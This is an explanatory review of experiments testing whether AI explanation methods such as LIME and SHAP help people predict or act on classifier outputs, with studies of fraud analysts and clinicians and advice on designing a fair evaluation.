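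One of the failures shows why word weights may be of little use for predicting the effect of an edit. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Its prediction changed to negative when "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid". LIME had given five words weights smaller than 0.04 and put the surrogate's intercept at 0.91, which gave readers no reason to expect that these edits would matter. It could not have given a weight to "devoid", which wasn't in the original sentence. The Anchors rule was the single word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied after the edit.

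The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME got the highest average rating for both kinds of data, including film reviews, where it raised accuracy by one point. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predicted whether students answered correctly. On the film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

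*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeated the forward test with a trained program instead of students. After 16 training examples, the program correctly predicted 94.2% of the outputs with LIME, 89.2% with Anchors and 82.3% with no explanation. The students' accuracy had ranked the three conditions in the same order. But the program received the explanation of each test input, which Hase and Bansal had deliberately withheld from people in this test. It may therefore have scored well with LIME only because the explanation contains the answer.

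### Detectors of machine-generated text

Earlier tests of explanations had used features that people find intuitive. Most people have some idea of what makes a film review positive or a salary high, but they know much less about what distinguishes ChatGPT's writing from a person's. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) therefore chose the task of detecting ChatGPT's writing in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*.

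Thirty-six students with a background in computer science each worked with one of three detectors and one of three explanation methods. They saw the detector's decisions on 18 short documents and predicted its decisions on 18 others. They then saw explanations for the first 18 decisions and predicted the other 18 again. To give the students a fair chance, the researchers paired each explained document with a test document that had a similar explanation.

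| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.741 | 0.644 | −13.12% | 0.006 |
| Anchors | 0.694 | 0.699 | +0.67% | 1.000 |
| SHAP | 0.755 | 0.778 | +3.07% | 0.551 |

After seeing LIME's explanations, the students gave 139 right answers out of 216, down from 160. That is a drop of 9.7 percentage points, or 13.12% relative to their earlier score. Yet LIME got the best ratings on all three questions about usefulness. On average, its users leaned towards agreeing that the explanations would help them predict the detector's behaviour (3.31 out of 5, against 2.84 for SHAP and 2.51 for Anchors).

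The p-value is probably too small, because the test treats the 216 answers as independent when they came from only 12 people. Accuracy fell for all three detectors, although none of the drops is significant on its own. Practice can't explain a drop, but fatigue could have contributed.

The LIME explanations were poor. To match SHAP's running time, Schoenegger and colleagues gave LIME 1,000 altered copies for two detectors and 500 for the third, instead of the default 5,000. Repeated runs on the same document agreed only slightly better than chance, with a score of 0.136 where 1 is perfect agreement. They also mixed sentences by people and by ChatGPT in one document and checked whether LIME's top word came from the kind of text the detector had named. It did 54.6% of the time, compared with 56.5% for random weights. The students may therefore have learned from noise, which makes the study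 weaker evidence about LIME at its best. But a user who can't wait several minutes for each explanation may well run LIME with similar settings.

The students may also have had a good strategy that the explanations disrupted. Two of the detectors were right 99% and 92% of the time, so a student who recognized ChatGPT's style could predict their answers fairly well by guessing who wrote the text. Schoenegger and colleagues balanced the documents by the detector's answer but, unlike Hase and Bansal, don't describe balancing them by whether that answer was right. A student who stopped guessing the author and looked for LIME's ten words instead could easily have done worse.

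### When the explanation is known to be correct

Better explanations might solve only part of the problem. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 people and a simulated AI that sorted line charts into two classes. Because they had written the AI's rule, they knew which part of each chart decided its class. They highlighted exactly that part or shifted the highlight so that it overlapped with that part by only 85%, 70% or 55%. Each person saw one level of overlap, practised on 20 charts with feedback and then predicted the AI's output for 20 more without feedback.

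Accuracy was lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no lower at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. So a method that scores somewhat better than another on a faithfulness test may not help users more. Even with a perfect highlight, only some participants predicted the AI's answers well.

Some people predicted the AI's output accurately but described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what it had used. An engineer who can predict a classifier's answers may therefore still be unable to identify a flaw, such as reliance on a hospital tag. People's ratings of their own understanding tracked their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, and a user of LIME doesn't know whether its explanations are.

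### When prediction is the real task

In most workplaces, people don't have to guess the model's output because they can already see it. Buçinca and colleagues call such guessing a proxy task. They argue that it makes people study the explanation, while people making a real decision can ignore it. From their experiments on the fat content of meals, they conclude that neither results on the proxy task nor people's trust and preferences predicted performance on the real task.

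*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) gives strong evidence that people skip explanations. Participants judged which university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation, and 87% of those shown it did not follow it. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. But the hidden instruction was in an easy case where the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read on. Participants who decided quickly were also no less accurate than those who took longer.

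The meals study's evidence against proxy tasks is narrower than its conclusion suggests. Preference and trust reversed between the proxy task and the real one, but the similar meals that people preferred in the proxy task also helped them catch more of the AI's mistakes in the real task. The study compared only two formats, so a match or mismatch between the tasks could easily be chance. The finding about preferences within the real task is more convincing because it agrees with the other two studies, in which people rated LIME highly whether or not it helped them.

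Some people need to predict a classifier's output in practice. A refused loan applicant with a letter and no access to the model must use counterfactual simulation to decide whether paying off a debt before applying again is worth it. A student who wonders whether a detector will flag an honest essay needs forward simulation. Developers and auditors rarely need to guess, since they can run the model on the altered input. A loan officer needs to know whether the output is right rather than predict it.

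Simulation tests are most relevant to people who are affected by a model but can't query it, and the evidence for this group is thin. Hase and Bansal estimate that LIME produced a gain of 5.25 points in counterfactual simulation on text and tables combined, with a margin of error of 10.59. Their participants were trained students, and affected people, such as an applicant reading a letter, would probably do no better.

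People can predict well with a model's help without understanding the model well. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) had 42 people predict bicycle rentals with help from a readable model, deliberately weakened by training it on too little data. The participants' predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. But they answered only about 48% of questions about how the model worked correctly, compared with 20% for guessing, and identified about a third of its weak spots, compared with 17% for guessing. They may have relied largely on common sense about weather and cycling to correct the model. An assistant that answered questions in conversation helped no more than a fixed list of questions and answers.

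### The average effect on decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026, *Journal of Decision Systems*) is a meta-analysis of experiments on real classification decisions. It covers 33 studies from 27 articles and excludes any in which people had to predict the model's output, so it complements the simulation studies.

The effect size is the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

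| Comparison | Participants | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The second row shows what explanations add. If individual scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.09 means that a random person with explanations would outscore a random person without them about 52.5% of the time. An effect of 0.52 corresponds to about 64%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's prediction.

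The pooled effect of 0.09 may be too high. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but 0.05 and not statistically significant in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect falls to 0.07, and its interval includes zero. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, but the differences between types of explanation were not significant.

An average this small could come from combining tasks where explanations help a lot with tasks where they do harm. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggest that the effect depends on whether people get feedback. They re-analysed 74 studies, comparing each team of a person and an AI with whichever of the two did better alone. Teams with explanations did worse than the better member when people never learned whether their answers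 were right (−0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people did get feedback, the estimate was +0.30 (interval −0.18 to 0.48).

The idea is plausible, since people can learn when to believe an explanation only if they find out how its predictions turned out. But no study in the set varied feedback experimentally, and only 24 of the 172 results with explanations came from conditions that had it. The studies with feedback may also differ from the others in other ways. A bank would struggle to provide feedback, because a loan can take years to default and the bank can't observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

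These experiments cover a small part of the field. Suh and colleagues found human studies in under 1% of papers on explainable AI, and examined the quality of the 128 they found. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many had participants compare the method with an obviously worse alternative, or simply asked whether they found it explainable, a question that would have made LIME look like the best choice for the text detectors.

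### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can also explain its own answers in ordinary sentences, which people may find easier to use than a list of weights. Hong and Roth (2026) tested such explanations with counterfactual simulation in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Twenty-eight people saw a yes-or-no question with an answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and predicted its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

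With explanations, people's accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more right answers in 700, which could well be chance. The explanations did make people much more confident, raising their average rating from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. In some cases, a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. One participant reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the model would call police officers' work dangerous.

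The result depended on how the researchers altered the question. Explanations raised accuracy by 6 points when the researchers added background facts, but lowered it by 2 points when GPT-3.5 wrote the new question. Starting accuracy ranged from 36% to 82% across the seven kinds of alteration. A researcher could therefore make explanations look useful or useless by choosing which kind to use, and the same is probably true of tests of LIME.

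Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions. The explanations raised the weaker one's accuracy by about 30 points on average and the stronger one's by about 15. On the questions that people had also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A developer who used language models in place of users would have greatly overestimated how much these explanations help people.

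GPT-4 is an old model by now, and newer ones may explain themselves better. Researchers still use the same kind of test. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026) uses counterfactual simulation to test both language models' own explanations and feature attributions put into words, so the two can be compared directly.

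## Tests with professionals doing their own work

The most direct test of an explanation is whether professionals make better decisions on their usual cases with it than with the model's output alone. The two most useful studies of LIME involved the same three fraud analysts and the same online retailer but reached different conclusions.

### Three analysts and 1,300 purchases

The retailer's model, a type of random forest, gives every purchase a fraud score. Software approves purchases with low scores and declines those with high scores, and analysts review the ones in between. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested LIME on these purchases, where the model is least certain.

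The analysts, all experienced users of the system, worked in three stages. They first saw only the details of each purchase, then the score as well, and finally an explanation too. The explanation came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method made for forests of decision trees. Every explanation listed six features in the same format, with green for features that lowered the score and red for features that raised it. About half of the purchases were fraudulent.

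| | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Good sales blocked | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |

An analyst who approved everything would have been right about half the time, so 51% is a very poor result. Jesus and colleagues conclude that the score made decisions faster but less accurate, and that explanations restored some of the lost accuracy.

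The evidence for the second part is weak. No explanation method changed accuracy significantly compared with the score alone. If we treat each decision as independent, a rough 95% interval for LIME's gain is −1 to +17 points.

The share of fraud also differed slightly between conditions. The published rates imply that about 46% of purchases were fraudulent with the details only, 53% with the score only and 50% with LIME. The analysts approved most purchases, so extra fraud lowered their accuracy. If half the purchases in every condition had been fraudulent, accuracy would have been 60.1% with the details only, 52.7% with the score only and 58.5% with LIME. This adjustment reduces LIME's apparent gain over the score alone by about a quarter.

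### One feature in nine explanations out of ten

The model used 111 features, but only 34 appeared in LIME's explanations, and one appeared in 89.7% of those explanations. For the same purchases, SHAP's explanations used 89 features and TreeInterpreter's used 107, so the purchases were not all alike.

An analyst who sees the same feature in nearly every explanation learns little about how one purchase differs from another. The repetition may come from LIME's default settings for tabular data, which make the weights less local than the method's name suggests.

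The analysts rated LIME significantly lower than both other methods on whether the explanation had helped them decide faster. Jesus and colleagues suggest that this was because LIME's explanations lacked variety.

The methods also gave different reasons for a score. On average, LIME's six features overlapped 41% with SHAP's and 23.5% with TreeInterpreter's. The analysts could not know which list to believe, and the study did not test which was most faithful to the model.

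LIME did best on one measure, agreement between the analysts. On a small set of purchases that all three reviewed, agreement was 0.53 with LIME, 0.41 with the details only and −0.02 with the score, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Similar explanations may have led to similar decisions, but the set was too small to support much of a conclusion.

### Repeating the study under working conditions

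Amarasinghe and colleagues then ran a second study with the same analysts and new purchases from the same retailer. They made the task more like the analysts' real work:

- About 15% of purchases were fraudulent, as in the cases that analysts normally review.
- Analysts could send a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague instead of approving or declining it. The researchers assumed that the colleague would decide correctly but added a time penalty.
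- Each condition had 500 purchases, up from 200 or 300.
- The main measure was money lost.

They also added two kinds of placebo explanation, one listing features picked at random and the other listing irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the purchase's timestamp or the last two digits of the computer's internet address. If analysts do as well with a placebo as with LIME, the content of LIME's explanation isn't helping them.

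### Counting mistakes in money

Accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad, but a retailer loses more from some mistakes than from others. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions cost, which they call percent dollar regret. With their cost estimates, it is

loss = (0.8 × value of good sales blocked + 3 × value of fraud approved) / (4 × value of all good sales)

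Approving a legitimate sale counts for four times its price because a satisfied customer is likely to buy again. Blocking one costs 0.8 times its price, since the customer may pay another way or come back later. Approving a fraudulent sale costs three times its price because the retailer has to refund the cardholder, loses the goods, pays a fee and may attract more fraud.

Suppose an analyst reviews four purchases: good sales of $100, $150 and $250, and a fraud of $50. The possible revenue is 4 × $500 = $2,000. Any one mistake gives an accuracy of 75%, but the loss depends on which purchase the analyst misjudges.

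| The one mistake | Accuracy | Cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the $100 sale | 75% | 0.8 × $100 = $80 | 4.0% |
| Approving the $50 fraud | 75% | 3 × $50 = $150 | 7.5% |
| Blocking the $250 sale | 75% | 0.8 × $250 = $200 | 10.0% |

The second study produced these results:

| | Loss | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Good sales blocked | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79.2 |
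| Score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51.3 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 57.7 |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 67.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 65.6 |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 56.3 |
| Score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 62.2 |

The differences in loss were not statistically significant, so Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that any of the explanations helped. Analysts took longer and felt more confident in their decisions with explanations than with the score alone. They took about as long with LIME as with random features, so the delay with LIME may be just the time it takes to read a list.

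LIME had the highest accuracy and also the highest loss. Accuracy is a poor measure here because an analyst who approved everything would have been right about 85% of the time, which is higher than the analysts' accuracy in any condition.

But LIME's high loss is weak evidence that it did harm. The analysts caught the same share of fraud with LIME as with random features, and they blocked fewer good sales. LIME's loss was still 2.6 points higher, most likely because the purchases in each condition differed by chance, and a few expensive frauds would be enough to produce that gap.

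The ranking also depends on the cost estimates. Analysts with LIME blocked fewer good sales but missed more fraud than analysts with the score alone. If every purchase had the same value, LIME would rank above the score alone when an approved fraud cost less than about 1.7 times the purchase price. A bank would need its own estimates, because the costs of approving a bad loan and refusing a good one are quite different from a shop's costs.

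### Why the conclusion changed

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusion to the design of the first study, particularly its artificial fraud rate and its use of accuracy as a metric. They also say the first study found that explanations significantly improved accuracy, but Jesus and colleagues reported that this gain was not significant. The two studies therefore disagree less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest.

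A simple check is to score each study by the other's measure. For the first study, this means combining its error rates with the real fraud rate and the cost estimates, on the assumption that all purchases are equally valuable. For the second, it means converting the error rates into accuracy on an equal mix of fraudulent and legitimate purchases.

| | First study, accuracy as published | First study, loss at 15% fraud | Second study, accuracy at 50% fraud | Second study, loss as published |
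|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 11.6% | 65.0% | 9.5% |
| Score | 51.0% | 13.8% | 68.7% | 8.9% |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 11.7% | 65.4% | 11.6% |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 11.5% | 63.9% | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 12.4% | 64.2% | 10.0% |

The score-only condition is the worst in the first study and the best in the second under either scoring method. So neither the new measure nor the arithmetic effect of the fraud rate can explain the reversal by itself. The analysts must have decided differently in the two studies, especially when they had the score but no explanation.

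The chance to ask a senior colleague could explain part of this, since the researchers counted every decision to ask as correct. But analysts had that option in every condition. Between the two studies, the share of fraud caught rose by 24 points with the score alone and by 7 to 15 points in the other four conditions. The analysts may also have behaved differently because fraud was rarer, which the recalculation cannot account for.

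Chance probably played a part too. The first study's score-only condition had only about 200 purchases, and the analysts' decisions on them were hardly better than guesses, so any explanation would have looked helpful by comparison. On this reading, the larger samples in the second study mattered at least as much as the realistic scoring.

### What three analysts cannot settle

The second study is better than the first, but it doesn't show that explanations make no difference. With 500 purchases per condition, the 95% margin of error on a difference in accuracy is nearly 5 points. The margin on the share of fraud caught is much wider, because only about 75 purchases in each condition were fraudulent. That share fell from 49.3% with the score to 38.7% with LIME, but the margin on the drop is about 16 points, so LIME could have made the analysts much worse at catching fraud or slightly better.

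Small effects could still be worth having. If the purchases under review included $10 million of good sales, possible revenue would be $40 million by this measure. Cutting the loss by one percentage point would then save $400,000. The study could easily have missed an effect of that size.

The order of the conditions is another problem. With only three analysts, the researchers could not give different conditions to different people, so they assigned purchases to conditions at random and ran the details-only condition first, then the score, then the explanations. The fall in decision time from 79 to 51 seconds may therefore be partly due to practice. Practice can't explain why the analysts became slower again with explanations, though fatigue might.

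The order also makes the placebo results harder to interpret. The analysts caught less fraud in all five conditions with an explanation, real or placebo, than with the score alone. Any list of features may distract people from signs of fraud, or the analysts may have become more lenient as the experiment went on. Mixing score-only purchases in with the explained ones would have distinguished between these possibilities.

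Finally, the results come from only three analysts, all of whom had already taken part in a similar experiment. Data on more purchases would make the results for these analysts more precise but would not show how others respond.

### SHAP and alerts, from 2019 to 2026

An earlier experiment, *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* by Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), did produce evidence that an effect was small. Participants judged whether a classifier had been right to flag each of a set of cases, called alerts. The participants were students, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about professionals.

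In the first of two experiments by Weerts and colleagues, 102 undergraduates judged ten alerts from a model that predicted high incomes. They answered once with the model's confidence score and again after seeing SHAP values. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. The researchers then ran an equivalence test, which ruled out a difference larger than their chosen margin of 5 percentage points.

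That is a stronger result than failing to find a difference, but explanations were easy to do without in this setting because each case had only five features, all visible at once. An explanation has more to offer a fraud analyst who would otherwise have to search through 111 features.

The second experiment used predictions about school grades from 13 features, with 57 participants, most of them graduate students. SHAP again made no significant difference to accuracy, but it did influence people's reasoning. For one pupil, 2 of the 20 people without SHAP mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of the 29 who saw that SHAP gave it a large value.

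Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, asked whether a different version of SHAP would work better. The versions differ in what they replace a switched-off feature with, such as zeros, averages or values from similar cases. The researchers compared eight versions with a no-explanation condition on fraud, credit, income and maternal health data. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, only five of whom were professional fraud analysts.

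No version significantly improved accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. The version with the best result multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.19, with a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 75% of the time without explanations, that interval would correspond to an accuracy of about 71% to 84% with them.

Some versions did raise confidence. The odds of reporting a higher level of confidence were 1.58 times as high with the version that fills gaps with values from similar cases as with no explanation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. The risk is plausible, but higher confidence alone doesn't demonstrate it. Direct evidence would show that people followed the model more often when it was wrong if they had explanations.

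They also tested whether computational scores predicted how people would respond. None of the scores, including deletion and stability, was positively associated with clarity or confidence. People were less confident when an explanation concentrated on a few features, although researchers often assume that short explanations are easier to use. A bank that chose its explanation method by these scores would have little idea how its loan officers would react to it.

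### What doctors think of explanations

Medicine has many more studies with professionals, but a large share of them ask for opinions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image models. In these studies, feature attributions often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations that showed similar cases or used clinical concepts improved both opinions and decisions in several studies.

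They call this evidence "methodologically fragile" and treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. Both fraud studies had three analysts each, so they would also have a high risk of bias by that standard.

In a pilot study from March 2026, *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, ten heart specialists and internists looked at three patient cases each. They rated LIME 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.2 for statements about what would lower the patient's risk and 4.5 for SHAP's global plots. One comment was that LIME is "too technical for routine clinical use". The computer science students in earlier experiments had given LIME the highest ratings, so its appeal may depend on technical training. The comparison with SHAP is uneven because SHAP's plots were global and LIME's explanations were local.

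Clinicians in the workshops and pilot study for *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) were more positive. They found that local explanations increased their trust, particularly when the listed features matched their clinical knowledge. But some found LIME's charts confusing and too slow to read in a busy clinic, especially when several features together contributed to a diagnosis.

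In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a June 2026 interview study, cardiovascular professionals also liked SHAP because its explanations agreed with what they already knew. One clinician said of the top feature, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance," which shows that the clinician found the explanation plausible but doesn't establish that it was faithful to the model.

*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a more careful way to measure plausibility. In one study of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, physicians ranked the important features before they saw LIME's list, so the list could not influence their rankings.

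### What happens to doctors' decisions

Many studies of decisions compare doctors who have both a model and explanations with doctors who have neither. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, from September 2026, 20 physicians predicted whether treatment would control a patient's lung cancer. Each judged ten real cases, first alone and then with a model's prediction and SHAP values. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65%. This result supports the combined tool, but the prediction might have produced the whole gain without SHAP.

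Amarasinghe and colleagues make the same criticism of a well-known 2018 experiment by Lundberg and colleagues, in which five anaesthesiologists predicted dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery. The doctors did better with a model and SHAP than with their own knowledge alone, but the experiment had no condition in which they saw only the model's score.

In the 2024 study *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, the 121 participants caught 10% of infections with a standard clinical rule. With a model's advice, they caught between 60% and 62%, whether the advice came with feature contributions, similar examples or just figures on the model's performance. The improvement in the title is relative to the clinical rule, and people did no better with feature contributions than with just the performance figures.

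The review by Ud Din and colleagues includes a similar result. Thirty-five neurosurgeons scored 87.7% with an AI's advice and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the image regions that influenced its advice.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reported a clearer benefit from explanations. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed possible skin cancers with an AI's predictions alone and with predictions plus explanations. Explanations raised balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on patients with and without melanoma, from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). This comparison does isolate the effect of explanations, and it involved far more professionals than the fraud studies.

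Instead of using LIME or SHAP, the system's designers modelled its explanations on dermatologists' own reasoning, which may be why the explanations helped. But some users can do worse even when the average improves. Only 34 of the doctors improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) also found that sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, varied in how they responded to a model's explanations.

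Doctors also have to recognise when the advice is wrong. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found that clinicians accepted a system's advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with SHAP values or the result alone. That helps only if the advice is right. According to the 2026 review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, clinicians' performance drops substantially when an AI's recommendation is wrong. Explanations often reduced their trust in unreliable systems, but occasionally made them more likely to accept bad advice.

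*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, August 2026) reports on an experiment in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and laypeople judged medical images. In some situations, adding an explanation to the AI's recommendation did more harm than good.

An experiment can't detect the harm of accepting wrong advice if all its advice is correct. In the 2023 study *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, marks on the image showed physicians where to find the suggested condition. The marks helped those who did not specialise in reading X-rays. But experts had checked all the advice beforehand, so a physician who accepted it without looking at the X-rays would have got every diagnosis right.

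## How to design a representative test

Suppose a social media company trains classifiers to remove abusive comments. Before a classifier goes live, an auditor reads a sample of its decisions and approves the classifier or sends it back. The company wants to know whether its auditors would decide better with LIME. This case favours LIME because comments are short and anyone can read a list of words, but a hospital that audits X-ray classifiers could follow the same steps.

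### Choosing tasks at random

The company should list the tasks and models it wants the result to cover. Each row might combine a policy (abuse, threats, spam), a language, a source of comments and a type of model. The company should then draw rows at random. The blog post *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022) contrasts this approach with designing an experiment around whatever format the researcher has a hunch about. *The generalizability crisis* makes a related criticism of psychology researchers, who treat participants as a sample from a larger population but rarely do the same for tasks, even when they clearly want to generalise over tasks too.

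With a random sample, the company can work out how much a run of successes is worth. Suppose LIME helps auditors on five tasks out of five. If it would help on a share p of all the tasks on the list, the chance of five successes is p⁵. The lowest p that gives this result at least 5% of the time is

p = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

A method that succeeds on all five tasks tested could still fail on up to 45% of tasks, at 95% confidence. It would take 14 successes in a row to support a success rate of at least 80%, and 29 to support 90%.

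Even this modest conclusion requires choosing the tasks at random. If researchers pick tasks because they expect the method to work on them, it could succeed on five tasks even if it works on only one in a hundred overall.

### Sound classifiers and varied flaws

For the tasks drawn, engineers might train 200 classifiers and give 40 of them a flaw. The other 160 would let them measure false alarms, which the husky experiment couldn't do. The company also has to define "sound". It could require a sound classifier to stay accurate on comments from a different website, the kind of check that exposed the newsgroup classifier's flaw.

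The 20% share of flawed classifiers is a guess, because nobody knows the true share. A test in which half are flawed would measure the hit rate more precisely, but auditors who see so many flawed classifiers may become more suspicious than they are at work. If the company reports the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately, others can apply whatever share they think is right.

The flaws should range from the kind that made the famous demonstrations easy to the kind that a company would actually worry about.

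| | Easy to find | Hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | The cue matches the label in 99% of the comments that contain it | It matches in 70% |
| Visibility | A single odd word, such as a website's name | The length of the comment |
| Frequency | The cue is in one comment in five | It is in one comment in 500 |
| Number | One flaw | Three weak flaws at once |

As Adebayo and colleagues did, the engineers should check that each flawed classifier relies on its cue. They should also include some flaws that nobody planted, such as those in old classifiers that the company withdrew after complaints.

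### Blinding and comparison groups

The auditors should not know which flaws to look for or how many classifiers have one. They should give written reasons for their decisions, because an auditor could reject a classifier out of general caution without having found the flaw. Raters who don't know which explanations an auditor saw should then check whether the reasons name the flaw.

The instructions need a pilot study, because they can change how people use explanations. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen and colleagues asked people whether making a piece of furniture longer would raise its predicted price. A draft of the instructions said that a positive importance score meant the measurement contributed to a high price. Several people misread this as a strategy and answered "yes" whenever the score for length was positive. The final version said less about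 the scores and let people learn from feedback.

The test needs at least three conditions: the classifier's scores alone, scores with LIME, and scores with a placebo explanation. Comparing only the first two isn't enough. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) calls that kind of comparison flawed because almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will make users more satisfied than none. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that placebos are still rare and cites a study in which they strongly increased people's agreement with an AI.

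Comparing LIME only with a placebo isn't enough either. *Sparks of Explainability* reports that a placebo can make people's predictions worse, so a method could outperform the placebo and still be useless.

A good placebo also has to look real. In the second fraud study, Amarasinghe and colleagues found that analysts rated information quality much lower when the explanations listed random or irrelevant features, so they evidently noticed something was wrong. For the comment classifiers, a better placebo would be a real LIME explanation of the same comment from a different, randomly chosen classifier for the same task. It would look just as sensible but contain no information about the flaws of the classifier under review.

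If the budget allows, a fourth group could type altered comments into the classifier and see how it classifies them. This is the obvious alternative to LIME, and the company could offer it to its auditors right away.

Every classifier should appear in every condition, with different auditors each time, so that no condition gets an easier set. The fraud study used different purchases in each condition. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, later calculated the loss from the fraud model's decisions alone, without an analyst. It was 16.4% on the purchases that analysts had seen with LIME and 10.2% on those they had seen with TreeInterpreter. LIME probably got the harder purchases, which would explain much of its poor result.

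The test should also mix the order of its conditions. Amarasinghe and colleagues ran the placebos last and suspect that by then the analysts had become better at ignoring explanations.

### A metric that matches the decision

Approving a flawed classifier and rejecting a sound one have different costs, and the choice of metric can decide which condition wins. Suppose the auditors catch 40% of flawed classifiers without explanations and 70% with LIME, but LIME also raises the share of sound classifiers they reject from 10% to 30%. For 100 classifiers, 20 of them flawed, these made-up rates give:

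| | Flawed, approved | Sound, rejected | Accuracy | Cost if a bad approval costs 10 | Cost if it costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-only | 12 | 8 | 80% | 128 | 32 |
| LIME | 6 | 24 | 70% | 84 | 36 |

The unit of harm is the rejection of one sound classifier. LIME lowers accuracy by ten points, but it is still the better choice whenever approving a bad classifier does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. The company should agree on that ratio before it sees any results, because afterwards someone can nearly always find a ratio that favours their preferred method.

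### Fixing the explainer's settings

Before the test, the company should also write down LIME's settings: the software version, kernel width, number of altered copies, number of words shown, random seed and rule for choosing which comments to explain. It can try out different settings beforehand on classifiers that won't appear in the test.

Suppose LIME doesn't help, but the company tries ten settings on the test itself and reports the best. If each setting has an independent 5% chance of looking helpful by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

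Some of LIME's defenders will find fixed settings unfair, since a skilled user would adapt them to each classifier. That objection is reasonable, and the company could test it by writing the procedure for adapting the settings into the plan. But it can't let someone who knows where the flaw is adjust the width until the flaw shows up.

### How many decisions

Suppose auditors are right 80% of the time without explanations, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 85%. The number of independent decisions needed in each condition is

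n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

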